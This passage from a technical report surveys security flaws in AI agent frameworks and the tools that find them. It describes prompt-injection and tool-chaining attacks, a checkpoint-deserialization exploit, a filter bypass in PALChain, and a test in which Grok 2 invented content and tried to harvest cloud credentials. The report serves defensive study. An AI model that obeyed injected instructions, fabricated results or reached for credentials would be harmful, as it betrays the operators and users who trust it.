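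Of those 82 flaws, 52 occur because the program passes the model's output to a tool as an argument without properly checking it. One was in a LlamaIndex component that answers questions about a database. The component puts the user's question into a prompt, the model writes a database query, and the component runs whatever the model wrote. A user could therefore ask for a table to be deleted. A read-only database login would have prevented the deletion, but not the reading of private records.

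The same mistake still appeared in 2026. Forkast lists two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel that let crafted prompts reach a shell on the host machine. It also lists a flaw in PraisonAI, another agent framework, which ran Python code written by the model without checking or sandboxing it.

An attacker can exploit LangChain's sitemap loader without contacting the agent. The loader reads a website's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages, and copies those pages into the agent's document store. If a shop runs the agent and the sitemap includes an address inside the shop's private network, the loader may fetch that page too, and customers could later get its contents by asking the agent questions. A sitemap that lists itself makes the loader repeat endlessly. The loader could avoid both problems by refusing addresses outside the website and keeping track of the sitemaps it has already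 read.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied a smaller and rather different sample of 50 advisories published on GitHub up to June 2025. Twenty-one concerned applications built around a language model, and the other 29 concerned software for running models, mainly llama.cpp and vLLM. Few of the projects are agent frameworks, but many agents depend on software of this kind.

The applications mostly had web flaws, such as request forgery and cross-site scripting. In the software for running models, the most common problems were denial of service (10 advisories) and code execution (7), often caused by errors in handling memory or rebuilding stored objects. A downloaded model file can carry an attack because the program must parse the file before running the model. A shop that runs its own model to keep customer data private therefore adds another program that parses untrusted files.

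Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found only three application flaws that directly affected the model or its data. All three came from ordinary access-control weaknesses, and one exposed API keys in a configuration file.

Neither study can show which projects are safest, partly because a long list of advisories can be a sign of careful maintenance. The 21 application advisories came from only 10 of the 89 projects that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues selected. The other 79 may have had no serious flaws, nobody may have looked for them, or developers may have fixed them without publishing an advisory.

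### Repairs that fail

Developers usually respond quickly once they decide to act. In Shen and colleagues' data, the median repair took 11 days. However, many of the repairs did not work:

| Outcome | Flaws |
|---|---|
| No repair | 62 |
| Repair closed the flaw | 104 |
| Repair works only if users configure it correctly | 12 |
| Attackers can still exploit the flaw after the repair | 43 |

In 24 of the 43 failed repairs, developers had added a filter that attackers could get around. In another 17, they had only published a warning or moved the risky code into a package labeled experimental. More than half of the failures involved model output passed to a tool.

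LangChain's PALChain shows how a filter can fail repeatedly. The module answered arithmetic and logic questions by having a model write a Python program and then running it. After researchers reported that the program could also run system commands, LangChain's developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers found a function that the filter had missed, and the developers blocked it too. Researchers then got around the filter by using Python's ability to inspect its own objects.

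One of the developers concluded that such filters are "impossible to guarantee", and LangChain moved PALChain to its experimental package. The command filters that Adversa AI tested in GuardFall had a similar weakness.

A list of permitted operations would have been much safer than a list of forbidden ones. Shen and colleagues argue that lists of permitted operations conflict with the open-ended purpose of agents because they rule out too many legitimate tasks. That is a real drawback for a coding agent, but it seems minor for a module that does arithmetic and logic.

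Some maintainers do not accept that these flaws are theirs to fix. A LlamaIndex developer wrote that "there will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL" and placed responsibility on those who build applications with it. A developer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, declined to restrict a component that runs Python, arguing that attackers can escape any sandbox and that administrators should not let their clients run code. A MetaGPT developer replied to a similar report that there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality. Shen and colleagues explain that MetaGPT has to run the software it writes in order to test it.

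MetaGPT has the strongest case, since a tool that writes software is of little use if it cannot run any. But that is a reason to isolate the code rather than leave it unrestricted. The Langflow developer is right that sandboxes can fail, but an attacker needs a second flaw to escape one. Even so, Shen and colleagues found only two flaws that developers had addressed by isolating the code.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report much longer delays than Shen and colleagues, but they counted the days from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the fix. The median was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for the software that runs models. If an advisory did not name the first vulnerable version, they assumed the flaw dated from the project's first release, so some of the periods are probably too long. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a maintainer can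 take 11 days to fix a flaw that has been in the code for a year.

### Check Point's findings

At the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented flaws in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) counts eleven flaws, including three LangGraph checkpoint flaws that Porat had published in June. The eleven flaws included unsafe loading of stored objects, request forgery, path traversal and use of memory that a program had already released.

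Tal gave higher figures in a podcast interview, Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. Over about a year, the team reported 21 findings, which led to 12 CVE numbers. That work also covered Cloudflare's Code Mode, which runs code for agents. Tal was surprised to find so many old kinds of bug and attributed this to how fast companies are building and adopting the frameworks.

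Many earlier attacks on agents relied on a dangerous tool, such as a shell. Check Point looked for flaws in the framework itself, which an attacker could reach even if the agent had only harmless tools. Suppose the shop's agent has a tool called `save_note`, which records a comment about an order. An attack on the framework's storage could then work like this:

1. A hostile email persuades the model to save a note that contains data in an unusual structure.
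2. The dispatcher runs `save_note`, which is a permitted call with no dangerous effect of its own.
3. The framework saves the tool call along with the rest of the run's state.
4. When the framework later loads that state, it mistakes part of the note for instructions to rebuild an object, and runs code that the attacker chose.

Tal points out that the request in the email may look innocent enough to pass a prompt injection filter. Schema validation is more useful here than against the $900 refund, because an argument that must be a whole number can't contain a hidden object. Validation doesn't help with fields that accept data of any shape.

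An attack on a file reader can be simpler still, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. According to Tal, CrewAI relied on a vulnerable PDF parser dating from 2005, and asking an agent to read a hostile document was enough to trigger the flaw. CrewAI's developers called a function that extracts text and, Tal believes, did not realize that it also processed images, fonts and compressed data. If a customer attaches a hostile PDF receipt for the broken mug, the harm could happen before the model receives any of its text. The shop could reduce the danger by reading attachments in a separate sandboxed process without access to the payment key.

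Callahan describes the flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework as the most severe of the eleven. An attacker could use prompt injection to plant harmful data in a checkpoint, and that data would run as code when another user rewound the session. In the shop, that user might be a clerk checking why a refund failed. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the framework's general release and paid Check Point $10,000. Tal says Microsoft reworked the framework's entire method of storing objects, whereas most of the other flaws needed only an added check or a corrected calculation.

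Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a different conclusion in its own study of attacks on agents. It stressed that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen is inherently vulnerable, and blamed the attacks on prompt injection, poor configuration and flawed tools. That was reasonable for the attacks it tried, but a developer who concluded that CrewAI was safe would have missed the PDF flaw, which needed neither a badly configured agent nor a dangerous tool.

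### Tracing data through the code

The flaws that involve model output have a common shape, so a program can search for them. The shop's developer might write this tool for the weekly summary:

```
@tool
def refund_summary(formula: str):
    return eval(formula)
```

Python's `eval` function runs text as code. If the model writes the `formula` passed to `eval`, and the model may have read a hostile email, a stranger could influence what runs. Security engineers use "source" for the place where untrusted data enters a program and "sink" for the dangerous operation, here `eval`. Taint analysis checks whether data from a source can reach a sink without a proper check.

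*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for AI agent code. Agent Audit recognizes the markers that LangChain, CrewAI and other frameworks use to declare a tool, treats the tool's arguments as untrusted, and traces them to operations such as running a command or querying a database. An ordinary scanner can flag `eval` wherever it appears, but it usually doesn't detect that a model supplies the tool's arguments. Agent Audit also searches for exposed passwords and checks MCP server configuration files for problems such as access to too many folders.

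The program gives each finding a confidence score. A possible flaw inside a tool starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 in other code. If the program finds a check on the data, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers 0.90 to 0.18. It leaves findings below 0.30 out of its report.

This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real flaws. Checking the data's type, for example, lowers the score. If the developer of `refund_summary` added a line to confirm that `formula` is text, the score could fall below the limit even though `eval` would still run whatever the text contained.

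Zhang and colleagues compared Agent Audit with two general-purpose scanners on 22 code samples that contained 42 known flaws:

| Scanner | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Bandit's results add up to only 37 flaws, so its figures are not fully comparable with the others. Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from material that the general scanners were not built to handle. Semgrep found none of the 10 flaws in MCP configurations and one of the 12 exposed credentials. It found nine of the remaining 20 or so flaws, which is still far behind Agent Audit, but the gap is much narrower than in the totals.

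The same team built Agent Audit and the benchmark, which tends to favor the scanner. The six false alarms are also hard to interpret because projects differ in their mix of safe and unsafe code. A large project with few real flaws could produce many more false alarms for each flaw found. Agent Audit examines one function at a time, so it can miss data that passes between functions before reaching a sink.

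Still, the scanner checked about 22,000 lines of Python in less than a second, so a developer could run it after every change. The shop would then find the `eval` mistake early, even if the scanner missed more complicated ones.

### Confirming a flaw by running the agent

A scanner may report a dangerous operation that no attacker can reach, for instance because the model never calls the tool or another check blocks the call. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each suspected flaw by running the agent.

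AgentLens first builds a graph of the agent's parts, with links wherever one part calls another or passes data to it. It adds suspected weaknesses, which it finds by searching public databases for similar flaws and by having Claude Code examine the source code. It also records the agent's existing defenses. AgentLens then looks for paths from outside input to a sensitive operation, writes a test input for each path and places it in a realistic conversation. It counts a suspected flaw only if the test causes a security violation with the defenses on.

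For example, the coding agent Aider has a mode in which one model plans a change and a second model edits the files. The call that passes the plan to the second model includes a setting that turns off a check on the first model's output. That setting alone doesn't prove that an attack would work, but AgentLens can connect it in the graph with what happens before and after the handover, then test the whole path.

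AgentLens confirmed 44 flaws in Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, 12 of which have received CVE numbers. It examined an average of 14 paths per agent and confirmed about 63% of them. The rest may have been false alarms, or real flaws that the tests failed to trigger. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent, so it is better suited to checks before a release than after every change.

Lv and colleagues also ran three tools on Langflow. AgentLens found 11 flaws, an earlier testing tool called AgentFuzz found 3, and Agent Audit found none that the team could confirm, even though it had found 95% of the flaws in its own benchmark. However, a competing team ran this test on a single application, and Agent Audit was never designed to confirm its findings. The headline claim that AgentLens finds 3.67 times as many flaws as AgentFuzz is also based on this one comparison of 11 flaws with 3.

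### Flaws that need several tools

A coding agent might search the web for a fix to a bug, download the most promising result, save it as a file and run it. Together, these steps let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine, even though each step makes sense and testing any one tool might not reveal a problem.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, built a program to find such combinations. It uses fuzzing, a method of testing software with many varied inputs, and works in five steps:

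1. **Find the dangerous tools.** ChainFuzzer reads each tool's source code and looks for operations such as running a command or fetching a web address. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can influence that operation.
2. **Work backward.** It looks for other tools whose results could become those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. In the coding example, this produces the chain of search, download, save and run.
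3. **Make the agent follow the chain.** ChainFuzzer writes a request, runs the agent and compares the tool calls with the intended chain. If the agent saves a file under one name and then tries to run another, for instance, ChainFuzzer rewrites the request and tries again.
4. **Insert a test attack.** The attack goes into the user's message or into outside content that the agent reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the attack while keeping the same chain of tools.
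5. **Check for a real effect.** ChainFuzzer confirms that the dangerous operation happened, then saves the request, the tool calls and the evidence so that a developer can repeat the test.

The third step matters because models often take a different route from the one a tester expects. Correcting the requests raised the share of chains that the agents followed from 27% to 95%. Changing the form of the attacks raised their success rate from 18% to 89%.

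Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents. Of these flaws, 302 (82.74%) needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them.

The severity of these findings depends partly on where the agent runs. In one type of attack, a user steers a remote agent into harming the company that hosts it. The same attack matters much less on the user's own computer, where the user could have run the command anyway. The 89% success rate comes from a persistent tester who knows the agent's source code, so it doesn't predict how often a single hostile email would work. It does suggest that developers should not rely on the model's refusals to make an unsafe combination of tools safe.

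A developer who knows about a chain can often break it in one place. For the coding agent, the obvious place is the last step, where a sandbox would limit what the downloaded file can do. Wu and colleagues' traces help developers choose where to break a chain because they record how the attacker's data traveled from the first tool to the last.

### Defaults and exposed servers

Default settings can also make a framework unsafe. According to Callahan, Check Point found that Google's ADK included a development assistant that could run code and, by default, required no login. The assistant did not appear in the list of available applications, so a developer could easily overlook it. The command that deploys an ADK agent to Google's cloud also put the assistant online. Anyone who found it could run code on the server and read the server's API keys and cloud account credentials.

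Callahan reports that Google at first refused to classify this as a bug, then released a partial fix, paid Check Point $3,133.70 and issued no CVE number. Google's deployment command puts the tool on the internet, so it should have left the assistant out or required a login. There is a case for omitting logins when the tool runs on the developer's own computer and only the developer can reach it.

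Google did issue a CVE number for the ADK flaw in CoreBreak that summer. A company that tracked only CVE numbers would have learned about that flaw but not about the assistant.

Langflow lets people assemble agents on a web page, and many run it on their own servers. The Executive Brief's *3 AI agent frameworks let attackers reach your keys and shells* describes CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in Langflow's file uploads with a severity of 8.8. Langflow used the file name the sender supplied without checking it, so an attacker could write files outside the upload folder. A server can prevent this by choosing its own name for each stored file and keeping the original only as a label.

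The Executive Brief reports that attackers were already targeting this flaw, whereas there were no known confirmed attacks on the LangGraph flaws. The developer's argument for leaving client access to administrators assumes that every administrator knows about the risk and keeps strangers out, and public Langflow servers undermine that assumption. A warning in the documentation does not protect a server that someone set up for a demonstration and forgot.

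Shen and colleagues raise the same concern about the 12 repairs that work only with the right configuration. Such repairs shift responsibility from the developer to the user, who may care more about getting the agent to work than about securing it. A safer default is to accept connections only from the same computer and refuse to start on a public address until someone has set a password. This adds a minute or two of work for an experienced administrator.

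### Disclosure, patches and slow updates

All the audits above depended on public source code, which let Check Point study six frameworks without permission from their makers and lets smaller auditors do the same. northecho's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* reports familiar problems in seven of nine frameworks, including missing logins and request forgery. Some came from incomplete fixes or checks. One kind of blocklist covered certain credential files but missed others of the same type, and some file operations checked a path in one part of the code but not in a parallel part.

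CrewAI was one of two frameworks, out of nine audited, in which northecho found nothing. Check Point later presented findings in CrewAI, and Forkast mentions a separate chain of CrewAI flaws that allowed code execution through prompt injection. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly when it covers so many frameworks, because the flaws may be in places the auditor didn't check.

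Public code also helps attackers. Strangers as well as maintainers can run AgentLens on a project before a release, because everything the program needs is public. Open issue lists can also describe flaws that nobody has fixed. Of the 221 flaws in Shen and colleagues' collection, 105 had no fix or a failed one.

Once a fix is published, attackers can look for users who haven't installed it. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that a scanner probed a decoy server for a flaw in PraisonAI 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed. The security company Sysdig had set up the server to record attacks. SecureW2, which sells security products, calls this exploitation in under four hours, but a probe only shows that someone was looking for vulnerable servers. Even so, an organization that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

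Hosted services can shorten this delay because the provider updates the software for every customer at once. Forkast contrasts them with self-hosted frameworks, where each company has to install its own patches. However, a flaw in a hosted service can expose all of its customers. Tal says Check Point broke the separation between customers on Cloudflare Workers, the service underneath Code Mode, and could obtain any customer's secrets.

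Cloudflare fixed the flaws, rated two of them critical and paid for the findings. It did not issue CVE numbers or a security advisory, which it said was the project's policy. This caused little trouble for its hosted customers, who received the fix automatically. But Cloudflare also distributes the software as a package that others can run on their own servers. Tal points out that anyone who had pinned their installation to a January version would get no warning, because tools that check for vulnerable packages rely on published advisories.

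Developers pin package versions because an unexpected update can break an application. The practice is safe only if somebody announces the flaws in old versions. An advisory can be a few sentences that name the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Maintainers who worry about helping attackers can leave out the details of the attack, although a determined attacker can still compare the old code with the new.

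Maintainers sometimes choose not to fix a flaw. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found four unpatched flaws in their sample of 50, including one in vLLM that its maintainers left because they reasoned that it affected only an unusual setup or an old version that was no longer the default. This is a defensible use of limited time, and because the maintainers published their reasons, users with that setup can protect themselves.

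Tal expects AI to speed up both finding and fixing flaws, but thinks most important projects will take one to three years to adopt this way of working. None of the projects Check Point audited had done so. Adoption is limited by the attention of maintainers, who still have to set up the process and review the patches. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues likewise saw no automated security checks in the build systems of the projects they studied, although a scanner as fast as Agent Audit would add almost no delay.

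The shop should keep a list of every package its agent uses, including the PDF reader that came with the framework, and subscribe to each project's release notes as well as its advisories. It should also be able to test and install an urgent update within a day. If an update would take longer, the shop can disconnect the affected part, for example by having clerks open PDF receipts themselves until the new version is ready.

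## Testing frameworks under attack

An up-to-date framework can still let a hostile email trigger a bad refund, so the shop should test its own agent with attacks before letting it issue refunds. Suppose the shop is choosing between LangGraph and CrewAI, so it builds an agent on each and sends both the same 100 hostile emails. The LangGraph agent pays 5 bad refunds and the CrewAI agent pays 20. If the LangGraph agent also ran a newer model, the model rather than the framework could account for the whole difference.

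### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of frameworks has to hold everything else fixed:

| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model, including its version and settings | A model that ignores more hostile text makes its framework look safe |
| Task | An agent with a vague task takes more of its direction from the emails |
| Tools and credentials | An agent without a refund tool cannot pay a bad refund |
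| Attack | One agent may face a more persuasive email than the other |
| Configuration | One agent may have approval switched on and the other not |

Configuration is the hardest to match, because the frameworks offer different controls. Testing each framework at its defaults shows what happens to a developer who changes nothing, while testing it with the best controls it offers shows what a careful developer can achieve. Either approach is fair as long as the tester uses the same one for every framework being compared.

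The tester should count attempted calls, executed calls and completed refunds separately. The tester should also count legitimate refunds, because an agent that crashes on every email would never pay a fraudulent refund.

### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) came close to this design. The researchers tested LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, all with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They kept the attacks, inputs and tools equivalent wherever the frameworks allowed. An attack counted as successful only if its forbidden effect occurred, such as a tool running or a file appearing. All four systems completed the harmless versions of the tasks.

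| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the user's request | One of four wordings made LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw open a secret file, while AutoGen resisted all four |
| The same instruction hidden in a document | The same |
| Misuse of a chain of available tools | All four read a secret file |
| Link redirected after the path check | All four read a private file |
| Path leading out of the permitted folder | All four blocked it |
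| Injected shell commands | None ran |
| Encoded instruction passed to a privileged component | LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw created the attacker's file, and LangChain created it under the wrong name |
| Request for a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line | A filter blocked it in all four |
| False claim in the conversation | Repeated in 66.9% to 92.8% of answers |
| False claim in long-term memory | Repeated in 45.1% to 49.3% of answers |
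| Forged delegation from another agent | Worked in all four without a check and in none with one |
| Forged approval from a reviewer | Worked in all four without a check and in none with one |

The prompt injection that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. Fake system updates and crude commands to ignore earlier instructions failed on every framework. The three frameworks that opened the file never put the secret in their final answers, so a tester who read only those answers would have scored every framework as safe.

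In the tool-chaining test, the agent had to summarize a report, but it also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files. The attacker told it to read a secret, encode it and write it to another report. All four systems read the secret, though they differed in how much of the rest they did. They gave the agent access to the tools without checking whether a call suited the task.

LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw all blocked a path leading out of the folder, but redirecting a link succeeded against them. In the first three, code resolved where the path led, while OpenClaw used a sandbox. Redirecting a link worked because the systems relied on an earlier check when they opened the file. Both results depended on how file access was set up, so a developer could get either one with any of these frameworks.

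LangChain's model followed the injected shell instructions, but an approval pause stopped the commands from running. The models in the other three systems ignored the instructions. Counting only executed commands would score all four systems the same, even though LangChain's safety depended entirely on the pause. In the reverse-shell test, a planning component without shell access passed its request to a component that had it, and nothing checked the request until the final filter blocked the attack.

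**Memory.** The share of answers that repeated a false claim from the conversation needs comparing with how well each system answered ordinary questions:

| Framework | Repeated the false claim | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% |

OpenClaw looks the most resistant, but it also gave the fewest correct answers, so it may have used the conversation less. LangGraph and AutoGen each had a second step in which the model reviewed the draft answer, with the same false history in its input. Both repeated the false claim more often than LangChain, which had no review step.

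The long-term memory test used one shared search system, which retrieved false records at the same 82.3% rate for every framework. Even without an attack, the systems answered only 24.1% to 33.3% of these questions correctly, so the test provides little evidence about memory that works well.

In the delegation test, a document contained a request supposedly made with administrative authority. Without a check, an agent with access to a protected file read it and disclosed the contents. The protected version first verified that the sender had permission to delegate the action. In the identity test, the protected version required a structured approval record rather than accepting a message supposedly from a reviewer. In both tests, the outcome depended on the check and not on which of the four frameworks was used.

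Lazer and colleagues decline to rank the frameworks because their protected versions included checks written for the test application, and each framework needed its own implementation. The results therefore describe those configurations, not what the frameworks guarantee. The results also do not show whether the model or the framework caused the prompt injection outcomes.

Their caution is justified. Outside the memory tests, the clearest difference between the frameworks is AutoGen's resistance to prompt injection, and this could be chance because the paper does not report the number of trials for that experiment. The model is also old, and Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark showed that it is easily misled. A newer model would probably attempt fewer bad calls, but a file tool that fails to recheck a link would still be flawed.

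### Five models in AutoGen and CrewAI

A test has to vary both the model and the framework to separate their effects. Nguyen and Husain did this in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025) by building the same university information system in AutoGen and CrewAI, with seven agents in each version. They ran 13 prompts on each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 cases. Some prompts asked the agents to reveal their instructions and tools. Others tried to reach internal web addresses, find secrets in files or alter a database query.

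The table shows how many of the 13 prompts each combination rejected:

| Model | AutoGen | CrewAI | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 38.5% |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 | 38.5% |
| All models | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) | 41.5% |

All five models ran in both frameworks, and AutoGen rejected more prompts with each of them, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap. Grok 2 accounts for much of it, however, and without that model the rejection rates are 50% for AutoGen and 35% for CrewAI. The evidence for ranking the models is much weaker, because the best and worst differ by only two rejections out of 26. Grok 2's overall score also combines a tie for first place in AutoGen with last place in CrewAI.

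The test does not separate the effect of the framework from the effect of how the agents were organized. In the AutoGen version, agents handed the whole conversation to one another, while in the CrewAI version a manager assigned tasks and collected the results. Nguyen and Husain suggest that explicit handoffs give a model more chances to refuse, and that the full history makes an attack easier to recognize. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One way to do so would be to build a team with a manager in AutoGen. A full history can also do harm, as with the shop's reader and payment agents.

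The scoring makes the rates harder to interpret. A case counted as rejected if the agents made no progress, even if they were only passing the task back and forth. It counted as a successful attack if an agent attempted a forbidden action, even if another safeguard blocked it. One of the 13 prompts was a legitimate request for student data, included as a baseline but still counted as an attack.

Some answers were invented, such as Grok 2's account of the contents of an internal web page that did not exist. In another test, Grok 2 actually wrote and ran code to obtain cloud credentials, and the code failed only because the machine was not in Google's cloud.

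Newer models have replaced all five, and AutoGen no longer gets new features, so the percentages are a poor guide to choosing a framework now. The test design is still worth copying because it includes several runs of each case and uses the same team structure in both frameworks.

### What model benchmarks measure

Most published scores for agent security come from benchmarks designed to compare models. AgentDojo, one of the best known, was used to test FIDES and CaMeL. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, 560 of which involve office work, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The benchmark hides the attacker's instruction in a tool's output and checks what the agent did. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. An agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal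 in the same run.

An attack in AgentDojo can fail even when the model has not recognized it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions and recorded no successful attacks, but the model had often put off payments because details were missing. For the main tests, the researchers told the model to act without asking for clarification. AgentDojo normally counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal, so they also report a looser measure that counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments.

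AgentDojo's standard attacks now rarely work on the strongest models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AutoDojo* found that these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense. The PIGuard filter reduced this rate to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's newly generated attacks got past the filter 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attacks had succeeded without it.

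The position of the attack text also matters a good deal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares identical text placed in a tool's output, as AgentDojo normally does, and in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description. Across 13 models, changing the position reversed which model was more vulnerable in 44.9% of all pairs. The median model's risk was only 1.4 percentage points higher than its tool-output score suggested, so most models had no large hidden weakness. Still, a shop that connects to a courier's tools should test both positions.

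Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of attacks, including false memories and backdoors (hidden triggers that change an agent's behavior). *SecureClaw* (2026) ran all 2,000 of its cases, which fall into five families of attack:

| Model without protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 1.9% |

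With SecureClaw enforcing limits outside the model, no attack succeeded and all three models completed more than 80% of the tasks. Attacks did succeed against the same models without SecureClaw, so the enforcement must have stopped them, at least the ones in this benchmark. The attack success rates without SecureClaw are not comparable with the much lower recent AgentDojo figures because the tests used different models and attacks.

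### Why a score does not transfer

A benchmark score measures a model together with the tools, instructions and agent loop around it. If the shop moves that model to LangGraph and adds a price check, fewer attacks will succeed. If LangGraph has a flaw in how it loads checkpoints, a benchmark that runs its own agent loop will not find it.

Several tests have measured the effect of changing the harness while keeping the model the same. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, another harness. The most effective attack route was instructions in a skill (an add-on file that tells the agent how to do a job) in OpenClaw, and email in Nanobot.

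*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) ran the same model on identical malicious projects in two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and found that neither was safer in general. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gave the model a chance to notice one of the attacks. Copilot CLI's security instructions helped the model catch a different attack, which got past Claude Code.

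*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three models and three harnesses on the same 450 attacks. It counted verified effects on the computer instead of relying on the agent's own account. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex had the highest attack success rate, at 68.44%. Changing the model generally made more difference than changing the harness, but the effect of the harness depended on the model. Adding a fixed amount to a model's score therefore can't account for its harness.

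How well models follow ordinary rules can vary in the same way. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, without any attacks. One Qwen model ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% correct) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The statistical evidence that harnesses affect models differently was only suggestive, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

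### Reconstructing one failure in different runtimes

When an attack succeeds, the agent's operator needs to know where the agent failed. Frameworks record their runs in different formats, which makes failures hard to compare. In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system that converts these records into a common format and diagnoses what happened. They call the diagnosis replayable because anyone with the recorded events can recompute it and get the same answer, without running the attack again.

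One scenario asks an agent to write to a protected file. In Goose, the model called a file-writing tool with the forbidden path. AgentTriage handled the run like this:

1. An adapter recorded the request, the tool call, its arguments and its result.
2. AgentTriage joined the call to its result by their shared identifier, which established that the write had finished.
3. It followed the recorded links back to the user's request.
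4. It compared the action with a policy that the researchers had fixed before the run, and reported a completed attack.

AgentTriage produces its diagnosis without using a language model. Every statement in the diagnosis must cite recorded events. If a necessary event is missing, AgentTriage reports the result as undetermined.

The researchers ran 12 scenarios, ten attacks and two harmless controls, on five runtimes with the same model. They repeated each one three times, apart from seven that TaskWeaver could not support, for a total of 159 runs:

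| Runtime | Forbidden action completed | Attempted only | Blocked | No consequential action | Permitted action, completed or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Zero | 6 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| LangGraph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| Goose | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 9 |

TaskWeaver, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework all have a zero in the first column, for different reasons. TaskWeaver blocked ten forbidden actions, but in the LangGraph and Microsoft setups the agent never attempted one, so their zeros don't show whether their controls would have worked. Ying and colleagues note that the model, prompts, tool descriptions and runtime all contributed to these outcomes.

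AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right, with the required evidence, in 85.8% of 120 cases that human reviewers had also judged. The best alternative, a language model given the same records, did so in 68.3%. But AgentTriage can only use events that its adapters record, and the adapters for TaskWeaver and Agent Zero have to create call identifiers because those frameworks do not supply them.

It also builds each diagnosis around the last completed action. If the shop's agent paid a forbidden refund and then sent a permitted email, the diagnosis would focus on the email. An investigator at the shop should check every payment in the record, not only the action in the diagnosis.

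### Tests that need no attacker

A test of the framework's own controls doesn't need a model that falls for an attack. The tester can write the bad reply and feed it to the framework as if a model had produced it:

```
scripted reply:   issue_refund(order=4417, amount=900)
expected result:  call refused, function never starts,
                  no money leaves the account
```

This works even if the current model would never request the $900 refund, and it gives the same result each time. Khan's tests of pausing and cancelling also left out the model. The shop still needs to test the model with live attacks.

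Joshi applies the method to a whole harness. A scripted provider, a program that replaces the model service, returns chosen replies. Some are complete, while others stop halfway through a tool call or repeat an identifier. An artificial clock reduces minutes of waiting to a fraction of a second. For tests with a real model, a relay between the harness and the provider can delay a reply, cut the connection or report an overload.

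The tests also need testing. Joshi makes small deliberate mistakes in a copy of the code and checks that at least one test fails. If none fails, a test is missing. Swapping the order of two parallel results, for example, changed 20 recorded outcomes. Crewroom's default test run once covered only one of its two operating modes, so failures in the other went unnoticed while every check that ran passed.

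Security tests should include ordinary tasks. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review. The change also stopped the agent from reading settings that some projects needed. The review missed this problem because it measured only what the change blocked.

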